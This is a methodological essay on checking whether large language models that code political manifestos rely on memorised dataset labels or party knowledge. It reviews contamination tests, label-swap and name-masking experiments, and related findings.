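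Nearly all the manifestos favour decentralisation, as the Manifesto Project's codes confirm, while the experts placed the parties across the whole scale. The LLMs' scores resembled the positions in the manifestos. If the models had relied on the parties' reputations, they should have placed parties known for centralism at the centralist end, so on this issue they seem to have used the text. The pattern is similar but weaker for the environment. On the other four issues, the manifestos mostly agree with the parties' reputations, so the results cannot show which the models used.

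A baseline that gives the model only party names would help. If the model placed parties on decentralisation more accurately from their names than from their manifestos, that would be strong evidence that the manifesto text had overridden what the model recalled.

Denney and DiGiuseppe use similar reasoning about a public database of terrorist attacks. Its coders labelled 11 percent of the test incidents as attacks of unknown type, but JEV gave that label to fewer than 1 percent. A model reproducing memorised codes would have reproduced "unknown" along with the other labels. Denney and DiGiuseppe call this weak evidence against memorisation, since JEV could have memorised some of the codes.

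Benoit and colleagues quote a reply from Gemini that it would not draw on specific Chapel Hill scores. Their appendix contains less reassuring replies. Claude answered that it could not say with certainty whether it had reliable data on the scores, and ChatGPT answered that it could not guarantee to suppress its prior knowledge, especially of well-known parties. None of these replies is evidence of whether the models used the scores, because a model has no dependable way to inspect its training data or the causes of its answers. The Gemini reply also came from version 2.5, whereas the study used version 1.5.

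In the most direct check, Benoit and colleagues removed party names and abbreviations from GPT-4o's summaries and had GPT-4o score them again. The new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.99 overall, and at 0.95 to 0.99 on individual issues. They call this compelling evidence that there was no leakage.

Only 1,412 of the 2,892 summaries contained a name to remove. The comparison covers 2,298 pairs of scores, so at least 886 of them compare a summary with an unchanged copy of itself. These unchanged pairs make the result look stronger than it is, but do not overturn it. If about 60 percent of the pairs included a changed summary, and all the disagreement came from those pairs, their scores would still correlate at about 0.92 on the European Union and 0.95 or more on the other issues.

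Party names therefore made little difference once a model had a summary. This is unsurprising, because a name adds little to a summary that already describes strict immigration policies. The check does not cover the summarising stage, where general knowledge is most likely to matter, because the summarising model read the full manifesto with the names in it. Masked summaries may also contain leaders' names, countries or distinctive policies.

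Benoit and colleagues also scored 23 coalition agreements. Nobody had published positions for these agreements on the same issues, so the models had no scores to recall and must have used the texts or general knowledge. Theories of coalition bargaining predict that a coalition's position lies between those of its member parties. The LLMs' estimates fell in that range 64 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for estimates from hand-coded sentences. But a model that relied on the parties' reputations would also tend to place a coalition between its members.

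On all six issues, the LLMs agreed with the experts more closely than the Manifesto Project's codes for the same manifestos did. On taxes and spending, the codes' correlation with the experts' scores was only about 0.55. Benoit and colleagues attribute this partly to the limits of counting coded sentences, and they may be right. The models' general knowledge could also have contributed, because the experts' scores drew on everything they knew about the parties, and a model that added its own knowledge to the text would come closer to those scores.

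### When coders know the party

A party's name can matter much more when the text is a single sentence. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) builds on an experiment by Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer, who had people label political statements with or without the name of an Austrian party attached. Only the names of the Greens and the far-right Freedom Party affected the human coders. LLMs given the same task reacted to all four party names, judging statements more positively with the Greens or the Social Democrats named and more negatively with the conservative People's Party or the Freedom Party named. The names also seemed to influence the LLMs more than the people.

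The Manifesto Project's coders know whose programme they are coding, which matters for validation because it could affect their codes. A thesis in the University of Gothenburg's archive, *Using Language Models to evaluate annotation bias in the Manifesto Project Corpus*, used fine-tuned language models to look for signs of this effect. It found that coders were more likely to label sentences about agriculture as environmental protection when the sentences came from green parties, and more likely to put green parties' statements about sustainability under "anti-growth economy". The statements were similar to those of other parties. Part of the difference could be legitimate, because coders read each sentence in context and a green party may discuss farming in a chapter on climate change.

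If the bias is real, a model can score higher by using the party's identity. Suppose a green party's manifesto has 100 sentences about farming. Under the codebook, 40 belong in environmental protection and 60 in agriculture, but the coder, influenced by the party's name, moves 20 of the 60 to environmental protection. A model that applies the codebook perfectly will match 80 of the published codes. A model that recognises the party and has learned how coders treat it could match more than 80 while following the codebook less closely. It could do so without having memorised any labels, and a validator who looked only at the scores would choose it.

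## How can a validator check whether a model has memorised a dataset?

A validator can test the model directly, which is useful because published scores rarely show whether a model recalled its answers. In some tests, the validator prompts the model to reproduce or recognise items from the dataset. Others measure the probability the model assigns to those items, which requires access that many commercial providers do not give. Nearly all of these tests detect memorised texts, so a validator has to adapt them to check whether the model has also memorised the labels.

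### Finishing an item

In *Time Travel in LLMs*, Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a dataset's name, the part of the dataset an item came from, the item's label and its opening words. They then asked the models to complete the item exactly as it appears in the dataset. In one item, a dog chases a cat up a tree and "it waited at the top". GPT-4 supplied the dataset's next sentence, "The cat waited at the top." Because some endings are easy to guess, they also used a control prompt that did not name the dataset. With that prompt, GPT-4 worded the sentence differently.

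The test used ten items from each portion. Under the best-performing rule, GPT-4 compares the completions with the originals and flags the portion if it finds one exact match or two near-exact ones. This rule agreed with human judges on all 14 portions when the model being tested was GPT-4, and on 13 of 14 when it was GPT-3.5. But the judges applied the same rule to the same completions, so their agreement shows only that GPT-4 can spot a match, not how often the test is right about the training data.

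Later evidence suggests that the completion test misses many of the items a model was trained on. Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Data Contamination Quiz*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 1,000 items from each of two datasets and tested them on 100 of those items. The completion test detected at most one of the 100. At that rate, a sample of ten items has about a 10 percent chance of producing a match. Results vary with the dataset, and GPT-3.5 had produced at least one exact match for each of three other datasets after similar fine-tuning.

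An exact match on a long, distinctive passage is strong evidence that the model has memorised that passage. If the passage comes from a manifesto, though, the model may have learned it from the party's website rather than from the dataset.

### Recognising an item

The quiz in the later paper tests recognition rather than full reproduction. GPT-4 writes versions of each dataset item with some words replaced by synonyms. The tested model then has to pick the dataset's exact wording from five options: the original, three of these versions, and "none of the provided options".

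Models often favour an answer position regardless of its content, so Golchin and Surdeanu first run the quiz without any originals. On 100 items from AG News, a collection of news reports, GPT-4 chose option A 29 times, "none" 71 times, and B, C and D never. When they put the originals in the positions it had never chosen, GPT-4 picked them 88 times in B, 80 in C and 75 in D. When they put another reworded version in B instead, GPT-4 still never chose it.

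The highest count is the upper estimate of the share of memorised items. The lower estimate corrects for lucky picks with the formula for Cohen's kappa, (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>), where p<sub>o</sub> is how often the model picks the original in a given position and p<sub>e</sub> is how often it picks that position when no original is present. For IMDB film reviews, GPT-3.5's upper estimate was 55 percent and its lower estimate was 46 percent, which implies that p<sub>e</sub> was about 0.16.

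The quiz worked well on the fine-tuned models. Its upper estimates ranged from 70 to 87 percent when all 100 items had been in the fine-tuning data, and from 2 to 5 percent when none had. But the models that had seen the items were tested just after training on them.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder trial on OLMo 2, a family of models with published training data. It compares texts from the training data with similar texts that were not in it. It reports the AUC, the probability that a test ranks a randomly chosen seen text above a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The quiz and the completion test both averaged 0.49. Many of the texts came from general web pages or code, where naming the source may not help a model remember. Still, the quiz's success straight after fine-tuning is a poor guide to how well it works on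 material that a model saw once or twice among trillions of tokens.

### Continuing a table

*Elephants Never Forget*, the study that found GPT-4 could reproduce well-known tables, used four tests:

| Test | What the model sees | What it has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Header | The first rows of the file | The next rows |
| Row completion | Consecutive rows from a random place | The next row |
| Feature completion | One row with a highly distinctive value missing | The missing value |
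| First token | Consecutive rows from a random place | The first token of the next row |

The prompt includes some examples of the task. A correct completion is convincing evidence of memorisation when the model could not have guessed the answer, such as a passenger's name or a measurement with many decimals. GPT-4 completed 125 of 136 rows of the Iris table and GPT-3.5 completed 35. The first-token test is less demanding, but the first token is often predictable, so *Elephants Never Forget* compares the model with ordinary statistical predictors that have no memory of the table. The miss rate of all four tests is unknown, because a model may have memorised rows that these prompts do not make it reproduce.

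Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, ran these tests on six open models. None of the models reproduced any part of the Adult census table, which has been online for decades, so the researchers wrote easier questions with five answer options. In one kind, about a fifth of a row's columns are hidden and the model chooses the missing values. In the other, the model chooses the real row from five. By the researchers' criterion, the questions revealed prior knowledge of four of the eight public tables, including Adult, and no prior knowledge of a table the researchers had invented.

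Silvestri and colleagues' criterion may be too lenient, because a model only has to beat random guessing. Someone who has never seen the Titanic passenger list could do that by knowing that first-class tickets cost more. Silvestri and colleagues also tested a version of each table in which they had resampled every column separately, so that the rows no longer described real cases. The models' accuracy on the resampled Titanic table remained fairly high, so they must have got some answers right without remembering rows. Silvestri and colleagues treat beating random guessing as the weakest grade of evidence, and also compare the models with guesses based on how common each value is.

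### Comparing the published order with shuffled orders

A file of test items has a particular order, and a model that trained on the file may have learned it. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turn this into a statistical test. They divide the file into blocks of neighbouring items and, for each block i, calculate

s<sub>i</sub> = log p(published order) − average log p(shuffled orders)

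where p is the probability that the model assigns to the whole block as a piece of text. If the model has never seen the file and the order is arbitrary, s<sub>i</sub> should average zero. If the average is clearly above zero, the model has probably trained on the file.

An important advantage of this test is that the validator can set the rate of false alarms. At a threshold of 5 percent, it will wrongly flag about one clean dataset in twenty. To measure how often it misses contamination, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia and known numbers of copies of ten test sets. The test detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times, with p-values below one in ten billion, but none of the three that appeared once. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies.

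The guarantee only holds if the original order was arbitrary. The sentences of a manifesto follow an argument, so any competent model will assign them a higher probability in their published order, whether or not it has seen them. The same problem can arise with the order of whole manifestos in a file if someone has sorted them by country and date. Oren and colleagues encourage dataset creators to shuffle their items before publication and to say so. The test can also miss a leak if the model's developer shuffled the data before training, as *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) notes.

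### Using token probabilities

Membership tests try to decide whether a particular text was in the training data. The simplest checks how well the model predicts the text, on the assumption that it predicts familiar texts better. Min-K% looks only at the least predictable tokens, because even an unseen text contains plenty of easy ones:

score = average of −log p(token | preceding tokens), over the k percent of tokens with the lowest p

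With k set to 20%, the score for a ten-token sentence is the average negative log probability of its two least likely tokens. If those tokens have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.04, the score is 3.9. If the model had trained on the sentence and gave them 0.2 and 0.3, the score would be 1.4. A low score therefore suggests that the model has seen the text, but clichés also score low because they are predictable. Other tests try to correct for this by comparing the model's loss on the text with a second model's, or by dividing the loss by the text's compressed size.

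*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) evaluated five such tests, including Min-K%, on models with up to 12 billion parameters and known training data. No test reached an AUC of 0.6, except on computer code. Min-K% scored 0.52 for the largest model on a mixed sample of the training corpus.

Duan and colleagues give two main reasons why it is hard to test whether a model saw a text in training. First, developers train on huge amounts of text and usually pass over it only about once, which leaves little trace of any one document. Second, unseen text overlaps with the training data. In Wikipedia articles that were not in the training data, on average about a third of all seven-word sequences did appear somewhere in it. The tests are also sensitive to small edits. When Duan and colleagues changed a few words of a text that had been in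 the training data, the tests often classified it as unseen with high confidence.

Duan and colleagues attribute the better results of earlier studies to comparing old texts with recent ones. A test can separate old from recent texts by their dates without detecting memorisation. This matters for manifestos because the obvious examples of unseen texts are those published after the training cutoff. These newer manifestos discuss new events and name new politicians, so a model may predict them less accurately for that reason alone.

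Newer work has improved on these results only modestly. Shi and colleagues tried 18 methods on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, matching the seen and unseen texts closely in vocabulary and, where possible, in date and quality. The best two methods, one of which was the simple compression method from 2021, had an AUC of 0.68. Min-K% reached 0.66 overall but only 0.57 on texts from the first and longest stage of training. Without this matching, a method's AUC on a given type of text could change by as much as 0.42, sometimes up and sometimes down.

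The exception was mathematics problems from purpose-built datasets such as GSM8K, on which the better methods averaged 0.88. A file of coded sentences is also purpose-built and has a rigid format, so it might be easier to detect than ordinary prose. However, the study provides no evidence that this would hold outside mathematics.

More computing power helps only to a limited extent. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) used one of the strongest known methods, which involves training many additional models for comparison, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

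*Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) concludes that membership tests work on LLMs only when the tester combines evidence from many documents. Suppose a test has an AUC of 0.55 on single sentences, which is only slightly better than chance. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the average score of 500 sentences from the training data will typically differ from that of 500 unseen sentences by almost three standard errors.

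But pooling also magnifies every other difference between the two groups. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested three methods that pool evidence this way on 25 open models. It concludes that they cannot yet consistently verify whether a model trained on a benchmark, and that none can reliably identify which portion was in the training data. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) reports that 201 of 335 results (60 percent) were correct in what appears to be the same trial. It distinguishes underpowered tests, which use too few items to detect a small leak, from invalid tests, which compare groups that differ in something other than exposure and so cannot be fixed by adding items.

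### Which tests work on a closed model

The ordering test and Min-K% need the probability of every token in a passage that the validator supplies, so they cannot be used on the many closed models that return only text. Oren and colleagues use "black box" in their paper's title to mean that the tester cannot see the weights or training data, but their ordering test still needs those probabilities.

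| Test | Works with text replies alone? | What a positive result shows | Main reason for a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Yes | The model can reproduce the passage | Faint memory, or a refusal |
| Quiz | Yes | The model recognises the exact wording | Faint memory |
| Table tests | Yes | The model knows the rows, if their values are hard to guess | The prompt fails to trigger the memory |
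| Ordering | No | The model trained on the file in its published order | Too few copies, or shuffling |
| Min-K% | No | The text is unusually predictable | One document leaves little trace |

*Uncovering the Tells* (2026) describes a newer method that needs only text. It measures how added context changes a model's predictions and combines the changes across a whole collection. The model does not have to reproduce anything verbatim. The researchers tested the method on 11 open models whose training data they knew, and report that the signal survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The method may therefore work on closed models, although outsiders cannot check its results against those models' training data.

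### Why finding nothing proves little

A model's refusal to continue a text does not show whether it has memorised that text, because the refusal may come from a rule about copyrighted material. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 often declined to complete items that the June 2023 version completed. Golchin and Surdeanu still found evidence of memorisation in both versions with the quiz, which needs only a single letter as an answer.

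A model's failure to complete text from the dataset is slightly more informative than its denial of having seen the dataset, but a model can recognise or use a text that it cannot recite. The problem is worse for labels, because a model might link a sentence to its code without being able to write out either the sentence or the rows around it. A denial is the weakest evidence because a model cannot check its training data. For the same reason, a claim to have seen the data is unreliable, and a model that says it has seen the Manifesto Project's codes may only have read about the project.

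A negative test result can be weak evidence that a model has not memorised a dataset. Suppose a validator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the model has memorised the codes, and the available test catches 30 percent of memorised datasets and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls only to 42 percent, whereas a positive result would raise it to 86 percent. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) says that detection in general can reveal a problem but cannot rule one out.

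### Testing for labels instead of texts

Even a clear positive result from these tests may show only that the model has memorised the text, not the labels. Golchin and Surdeanu put the label in the completion prompt because they reason that a model that has seen an item has also seen its label. This reasoning fails for manifestos, which are on party websites without the project's codes. In the quiz, every option carries the correct label, and Silvestri and colleagues never hide the label column.

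A validator can reverse the completion test by withholding the sentence and asking for its code, so that the model can only guess or draw on memorised data. In the prompt, the validator names the Manifesto Project, the party, the country and the election, gives the position of a quasi-sentence, such as number 214 of 1,020, and asks for exactly one code from a list of valid ones. The validator also has to switch off web search and other tools, because the model could otherwise look up the answer.

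Some guesses are good, though. A model that knows a Green party's priorities will often be right if it always answers with the code for environmental protection. The validator should therefore compare the model with a simple rule that always gives the most frequent code in the manifesto. Suppose that, on 1,000 quasi-sentences, the rule is right 120 times and the model 150 times. On 90 of them only the model is right, and on 60 only the rule is. McNemar's test, which uses just these disagreements, gives

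z = (90 − 60) / √(90 + 60) = 2.45

A lead this large would arise by luck less than 1 percent of the time. But it does not show that the model has memorised the codes, because a better guessing rule might score about as well. Manifestos tend to keep sentences on one topic together, and a party may take its topics in a similar order at each election. A rule could therefore guess the most frequent code at the same relative position in the party's other manifestos. If that rule is right 148 times, the model's 150 correct answers are little evidence of memorisation.

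A model can score well on the next-row test by Yang and colleagues by following simple rules rather than recalling the table. They gave models ten consecutive rows of a public table and asked for the next one. On a table of hospitals, DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 47 percent of the cells right, counting only values that had not appeared in the same column of the prompt. Yang and colleagues then removed every cell that a simple rule could predict, for example because the value was the most common in its column, usually followed the previous value, or was one higher or lower than it. DeepSeek got 3 of the remaining 144 cells right, or 2.1 percent.

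Even some of the remaining hits may have been luck. Across all the tables and models, the highest accuracy on hard cells was 8.5 percent. On a table of beers, many answers were real beers from the right brewery but not the next one in the file, which suggests that they came from general knowledge of beer rather than memorisation of the table.

A validator can screen manifesto codes in the same way, by discarding every quasi-sentence whose code a simple rule gets right. The validator can then repeatedly shuffle the official codes among the remaining quasi-sentences within each manifesto and score the same model answers against each shuffle. This shows how many correct answers to expect from a model that has learned roughly which codes a manifesto contains but not which quasi-sentences they belong to.

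The sample has to be large. If luck produces hits on 3 percent of the hard items and the model also recalls 2 percent of them, 1,000 items will yield about 49 hits instead of 30, a clear difference. With 200 items, the expected counts are about 10 and 6, a difference that luck could easily explain.

A positive result could also mean that the model remembers the text rather than the codes. A model that has memorised a manifesto might work out that its 214th sentence concerns hospitals and choose a code from that. The validator can check by coding some equally well-known manifestos for which no sentence codes are public. If the model does just as well on those, it is not using memorised codes.

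A negative result from this first test is especially weak evidence that the model has not memorised the dataset. A file of coded sentences may not number its rows, so the model would have to count hundreds of them to find the right one. In such a file, the sentence itself is the natural cue for recalling its code.

In the second test, the validator supplies part of that cue by giving the model the first half of the quasi-sentence and asking for the rest of the row as it appears in the project's data, including the code. A model that has memorised the row should complete "National supports a policy of" with "full employment" and 408. This sentence is one of the project's published worked examples, which are too exposed for the main sample but useful for checking the test itself. If the test detects no memorisation even in these examples, it may be too weak to detect any.

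Half a sentence can also reveal the topic, so the comparison has to change. The validator should first ask the model to code the half-sentences using the codebook, without mentioning the project, and discard those it gets right. The same procedure on newly coded sentences from comparable texts shows how many of the remaining codes a model finds by luck or by knowing the project's habits. The results then fall into four groups:

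| Rest of the sentence | Code | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced | Right more often than on new sentences | The model has memorised texts with their codes |
| Reproduced | No better than on new sentences | The model has memorised only the texts |
| Not reproduced | Right more often than on new sentences | The model may remember codes without the exact wording, or the new sentences were harder |
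| Not reproduced | No better than on new sentences | The test has found no memory, which may still exist |

Both tests become more sensitive if the provider returns probabilities for the model's output tokens. The validator can then check whether the official code is more probable than expected from the comparison, even when the model's first choice is a different code.

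## How can a validator check whether a model codes from the text?

Finding no trace of memorised labels is only weak evidence that a model codes from the text, because a model can use labels that it cannot reproduce. A validator can also change the coding task so that a memorised label becomes wrong or useless, then check whether the model still gives the right answer. If it does, it must have used the text and the codebook, at least for those items.

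### Changing the codebook

Halterman and Keith designed three such tests. In one, they replace the category names with neutral ones such as LABEL_1 and keep the definitions unchanged. The correct label for a report of two crowds fighting is then the one given with the definition of a riot.

Another test shuffles the original names among the definitions. If the definition of a riot now carries the name ASSASSINATION, ASSASSINATION is the right label for the text about the two crowds.

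The exclusion test adds a rule to the codebook that a category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and adds the sentence "And we also support elephants" to the document. The model codes all four combinations of original and changed codebook and document. It passes only if it drops the original category when both the rule and the elephant sentence are present and keeps it in the other three cases. A model that drops the category at any mention of an elephant therefore fails.

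Halterman and Keith ran the tests with Mistral-7B and Llama-8B on the BFRS dataset of political violence in Pakistan. Both models did poorly on the exclusion test, and both scored lower with neutral or swapped category names than with the original ones. Removing the definitions from an already shortened codebook, which left only the category names, even raised Mistral's score.

These failures are not evidence that the models had memorised BFRS. A model that classifies a report by the ordinary meanings of "riot" and "assassination" will answer RIOT under the swapped codebook, and so would a model that had memorised the official label. In the first version of their paper, Halterman and Keith use the term "universal label assumption" for the idea that a category's name is enough to classify a text. Relying on names is a problem even for data that never leaked. One American protest dataset counts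 rallies in support of a person as protests, while a widely used scheme for coding political events excludes them. A model that goes by the word "protest" will code these rallies the same way under both definitions.

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, repeated the swap on all three of Halterman and Keith's datasets, with ten random reassignments and 1,000 documents from each. Mistral-7B's answers, in percent, were:

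| Dataset | Followed the reassigned definition | Kept the original label | Gave another valid label | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protests in the United States | 10.8 | 55.8 | 32.4 | 1.1 |
| Political violence in Pakistan | 12.9 | 20.9 | 65.3 | 0.9 |
| Manifestos | 3.2 | 30.3 | 57.9 | 8.6 |

Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model, did no better on manifestos. In a smaller trial with 200 sentences and one reassignment, it kept the original label about half the time and never followed the reassigned definition. Mishra and colleagues did not test any current commercial models, which may behave differently.

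They also fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each dataset's human labels and repeated the test on documents outside the fine-tuning data. Both models kept the original label more often on all three datasets, by 5 to 29 percentage points. Only Llama on manifestos became clearly more likely to follow the reassigned definitions, by 2 points. The fine-tuning data did not include the test documents' labels, so the models had learned general patterns in how each dataset was coded. A failed swap test can therefore result from familiar label names, learned coding patterns or recall of individual labels.

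A validator can distinguish recall from the effects of names and habits by running the same swap on comparable texts that people have newly coded in private. If the model keeps the original labels just as often on the private texts, names and habits are enough to explain the failure. If it keeps them much more often on the public ones, recall becomes a more likely explanation.

Neutral category names seem to cause much less trouble than swapped ones. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on a detailed codebook for coding what one political actor does to another. With the original 15 category names, average accuracy was 0.62. With neutral names that meant nothing, weighted F1 was 0.52, so the models could still apply the definitions fairly well. When the names were swapped and pointed to other categories,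 weighted F1 was 0.08. Accuracy and F1 are different measures, but that hardly matters for a drop this large.

Part of that failure may come from the prompts. He et al. left some original names in the instructions and definitions, and the swapped version also kept the original output examples. A validator should change every mention of a name, including the labels of any coded examples. When Mishra et al. gave every definition a new name but left the old labels on the examples, Mistral's F1 was about 0.02. When they relabelled the examples to match, it was between 0.49 and 0.70, depending on the dataset.

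Any change to a prompt will alter some answers. When He and colleagues reversed the order of the codebook's entries, which should make no difference, 21 percent of the predictions changed, though accuracy hardly did. A validator should run a harmless change like this for comparison before drawing conclusions from a few altered labels. Models can also be too compliant. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) warns that they will confidently apply an incorrect definition if the prompt contains one.

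Passing the neutral-name or swapped-name test does not rule out recall. A model that has memorised a sentence's official code as 504, welfare state expansion, can find the definition of welfare state expansion in the altered codebook and return whatever name is attached to it. *DatalogBench* (2026), which tests whether models can write programs in a logic language, has the same difficulty. All its tasks come from public sources, with the names changed so that a program copied word for word would fail. A model could still remember how the program works and rewrite it with the new names.

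The exclusion test is harder to pass by recall because it changes the right answer. With manifestos, a validator could do the same by editing the sentence. Changing "We will raise pensions" to "We will cut pensions" moves it from welfare state expansion to welfare state limitation. A model that returns the memorised code for the original sentence will get the edited one wrong.

### When the text gives no answer

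A model that always follows the text over its memory may still use its memory when the text is unclear. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, tested this with 995 people from the most viewed biographies on English Wikipedia and gave each up to four control names. One shared the person's first name, one shared the surname, one differed from the full name by a single edit, and one was an unrelated synthetic name matched on region and gender.

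They then wrote short texts about an ordinary person and inserted each name in turn. The models had to label the person's occupation, country, age bracket and gender, using only what the text stated or clearly implied. If the text did not give enough information, the right answer was "cannot determine". Each name appeared in four kinds of text:

| Evidence | What the text contains | Right answer |
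|---|---|---|
| Explicit conflict | Facts that do not fit the famous person, such as being a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg | The facts in the text |
| Implicit conflict | The same facts as clues, such as a birth year and a job fixing leaking pipes | The facts the clues imply |
| Missing | Only unrelated details, such as joining a community choir | Cannot determine |
| Consistent | Facts that fit the famous person | The facts in the text |

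The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Given only the names, they recognised between 93 and 99 percent of the famous people, so they could have drawn on prior knowledge as well as the text.

When the text conflicted with that knowledge, none of the three models gave the remembered answer for any name, whether the conflict was explicit or implicit.

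When the text didn't give a person's occupation, age or country, Claude and Gemini always answered "cannot determine", but GPT-5.6 Luna often did not. It gave the remembered occupation 17.0 percentage points more often for famous names than for synthetic ones, the remembered age bracket 14.9 points more often, and the remembered country 6.8 points more often. For example, it coded Sheryl Crow's occupation as entertainment from a text that said only that she liked long walks and kept a small vegetable garden.

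The controls show that the effect came from knowledge of particular people. Sharing only a first name or a surname with someone famous had no effect, and a near-miss name produced a remembered answer about 1 percent of the time. The names of the 14 famous people whom GPT-5.6 Luna had failed to recognise also had no effect. The effect on occupation was 30.7 points for people in the public eye all year but 7.3 points for those whose page views had peaked in a single month.

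GPT-5.6 Luna gave 359 specific answers about famous people's occupation, age or country when the text contained no such information, so all 359 were wrong as labels for the text. However, 354 of them (98.6 percent) were true of the person, and a validator who checked them against an encyclopaedia would have found almost no mistakes.

Instructions that seem to encourage careful work made the problem worse. When Wang and Song added a warning that experts would check the labels and that inaccurate annotators would be removed, the gap for occupation rose from 17.0 to 25.7 points. Promising a bonus for every specific answer raised it to 29.3. Prompts for coding political text often require a category for every item, which may create similar pressure to guess.

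The texts were short and artificial, each model answered each prompt once, and only one of the three models filled the gaps from memory. The remembered facts were also about people rather than labels from a dataset. Still, the results show that a contradiction test can miss recall entirely, because GPT-5.6 Luna would have passed any test in which the text conflicted with its memory. Similarly, a model could pass the exclusion test on every manifesto sentence and still use remembered codes for the vague ones.

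Manifestos contain many vague sentences. Halterman and Keith found that nobody could identify the right label for some passages without the preceding ones, so they included the previous quasi-sentence in the prompt. To test a model, a validator could ask two people to code quasi-sentences such as "This must never happen again" without context, then give the model those that neither person can code, also without context.

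The project's own coder had the whole manifesto, so the official codes contain information that these sentences lack. If the model matches the codes more often than simple guessing rules do, it must have got that information from somewhere else. It may have memorised the codes, or it may have memorised the manifesto, including the text before the sentence. Equally well-known manifestos without public sentence codes can help to distinguish these two explanations, as with the completion probes described earlier.

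### Hiding party and leader names

Wang and Song either reminded GPT-5.6 Luna that the person in the text might share a name with a public figure but was not that figure, or masked the name with "[PERSON]". Each remedy reduced the model's remembered answers on occupation, age and country to zero.

A validator can also use masking as a test by running every item with and without the names and flagging those where the answers differ. In Wang and Song's data, this flagged 12.5 percent of GPT-5.6 Luna's items. Among texts that did support an answer, it falsely flagged only 0.1 percent.

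For political texts, the obvious names to mask are those of parties and their leaders. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, measured how large the effect of Austrian party names, described earlier, is. Two ChatGPT and two Llama models labelled 200 manifesto statements about immigration as positive, negative or neutral, with no party named and with each of four parties:

| Party named | Main change from the version without a party |
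|---|---|
| Greens | Positive labels up 13.9 points |
| Social Democrats | Positive labels up 6.7 points |
| Freedom Party (far right) | Negative labels up 17.2 points |

The effect of the People's Party was smaller.

Each statement appeared with every party, so the shifts come from what the models had learned about the parties in general, not from remembered labels for particular statements. A drop in score after masking therefore does not show that a model had memorised a dataset.

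The party names had the most influence on unclear statements, much as in Wang and Song's experiment. Of the statements GPT-4o had called neutral, it changed 18 percent to positive and none to negative when the Social Democrats were named. The topic also mattered, because on 200 statements from parliamentary debates and press releases, mostly about less divisive issues, the models showed no consistent difference in how they treated the four parties.

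Telling the models to ignore the party did not remove the bias, whereas Wang and Song's reminder worked completely. This may be partly because the models in the Austrian experiment were older. The instructions also differed. Wang and Song told the model that its knowledge was about somebody else, while Vallejo Vera and Driggers asked it to disregard knowledge that did apply to the named party. Masking is the safer choice until someone has tested such an instruction on current models with political text.

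Masking can remove information that a coder needs. Vallejo Vera and Driggers give the example "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants," which could be friendly or hostile, depending on who wrote it. The Manifesto Project also has a category for favourable mentions of countries with which the party's own country has a special relationship. A coder cannot tell whether it applies to "We will deepen our friendship with [COUNTRY]". A leader's name can also matter, if a sentence praises "the Thatcher reforms" without saying what they were.

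A human coder can show how much of this information masking removes. Suppose masking lowers the model's score by 5 points. If an independent coder's score falls by 4 points on the same items, most of the model's drop comes from losing information that coders legitimately use. If the coder's score does not fall, the model was relying on the names in a way the coder was not.

A model whose score stays the same after masking may still be using recall. It can recognise a manifesto from a slogan or an unusual policy, and if it has memorised the code for a particular sentence, it can reproduce that code without seeing the party's name.

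### Rewording the items

Paraphrasing is meant to detect recall of particular sentences. The validator rewords each item without changing its meaning or correct code, then compares the model's scores on the original and reworded versions. If the model relied on having seen the exact wording, it should score lower on the reworded items.

Paraphrasing a sentence can change which code is correct. "National supports a policy of full employment" has the official code 408, economic goals. "Every worker deserves a job" has a similar meaning, but a coder might well put it under 701, favourable mentions of labour groups. If an LLM writes the paraphrases, it may also make the items easier by replacing odd expressions with standard ones such as "expand the welfare state". People who have not seen the official codes should therefore code the paraphrases before the model does.

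Paraphrasing may still change how hard the sentences are to code, so a validator can estimate this effect by paraphrasing new, privately coded sentences in the same way. Suppose the model's score falls from 0.80 to 0.74 on the public sentences and from 0.71 to 0.69 on the new ones. Rewording alone seems to lower the score by about 0.02, so the remaining 0.04 of the drop on the public sentences needs another explanation, and memorisation is a good candidate.

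A small gap is less informative, because a model that has memorised a sentence's content can still draw on it when the sentence is paraphrased, as happened in some of the contamination experiments described earlier.

### Comparing items from before and after the training cutoff

A validator can also leave the items unchanged and compare the model's score on items whose labels were public before its training cutoff with its score on items whose labels appeared later. The model cannot have memorised the later labels, so a lower score on those items may mean that recall raised its score on the earlier ones.

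*Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2023) is an early comparison of this kind, covering 12 models and 16 datasets. The dataset was older than the model's training data in 136 of the 192 combinations and newer in the other 56. On the older datasets, models were more likely to beat the simple rule of always giving the most common answer. Li and Flanigan point out that the newer datasets may have been harder, and that some may have leaked despite their dates. The models they tested are long out of date, but both objections apply to every later study of this kind.

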